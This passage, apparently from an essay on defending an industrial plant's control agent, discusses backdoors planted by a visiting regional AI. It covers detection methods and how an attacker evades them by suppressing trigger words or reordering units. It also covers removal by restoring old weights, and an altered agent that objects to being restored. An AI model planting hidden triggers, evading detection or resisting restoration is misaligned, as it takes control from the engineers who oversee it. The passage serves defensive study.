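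A method that compares the two models' outputs on ordinary text did as well at first, ranking "hate" second. The researchers then trained the model to suppress such words whenever the trigger was absent, and "hate" fell to 789th in that method's ranking, while the best weight-based method still ranked it third. But reordering the units inside the model, which doesn't affect its answers, stopped the weight-based methods from finding the backdoor, so no single method worked against both changes.

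These rankings also make the methods look more useful than they would be in practice, because the researchers knew which word to look for. An engineer would have to pick it out of a list without knowing what the regional AI might have hidden. Some apparent discoveries were false alarms. One method ranked the trigger just as highly in a control model that had seen the same prompts but learned no hidden behaviour. The methods are worth using, since they take little effort once the plant has the old weights, but a clean result would be weak evidence about a controller that had practised evading them.

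### Restoring the old agent

The plant can also remove a backdoor without finding it. Further training is unreliable for this. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that its answers stay the same but the standard training method can't change it. They suggest instead averaging the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input, so that a small trigger has little effect. However, a trainer who knows how much the plant alters the inputs can prepare a larger trigger, and altering the inputs too much makes the ordinary answers worse.

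Restoring the old weights removes whatever the visit added, however well hidden. If the plant does this on the evening after a two-hour repair, the agent loses a few hours of learning. That loss seems small, so doing this should probably be routine after any visit that could have altered the agent. The choice is harder if the engineers become suspicious 90 days later, because restoring the weights then could also erase what the agent has learned about how the plant behaves in winter.

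The plant can reduce this loss by storing the sensor records and the engineers' corrections separately from the weights. It can then restore the old agent and retrain it on that material, leaving out anything that came from the regional AI. The plant should run the training itself and choose the random numbers, since the lattice backdoor requires only control over them. But an altered agent has been running the pumps for those 90 days, so the records partly reflect its decisions. An engineer would have to look for periods when it behaved oddly and exclude those records.

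The newest snapshot may not be clean either. If the regional AI altered the agent in March and visited again in June, the June snapshot contains the March change. The plant should therefore keep several snapshots, including one from before the first visit. If the regional AI's company originally trained the agent, no snapshot is free of that company's influence.

An altered agent might sincerely object to being restored, so it can't have a veto over restoration as it does over invitations. But whoever can restore the agent has great power over it, and the regional AI would gain a lot from being able to roll back an agent that had learned to distrust it. The regional AI's company should therefore have no part in restorations, and the engineer and the inspector should both have to approve each one. They should also keep the replaced version so that someone can later check whether its objection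 was right.
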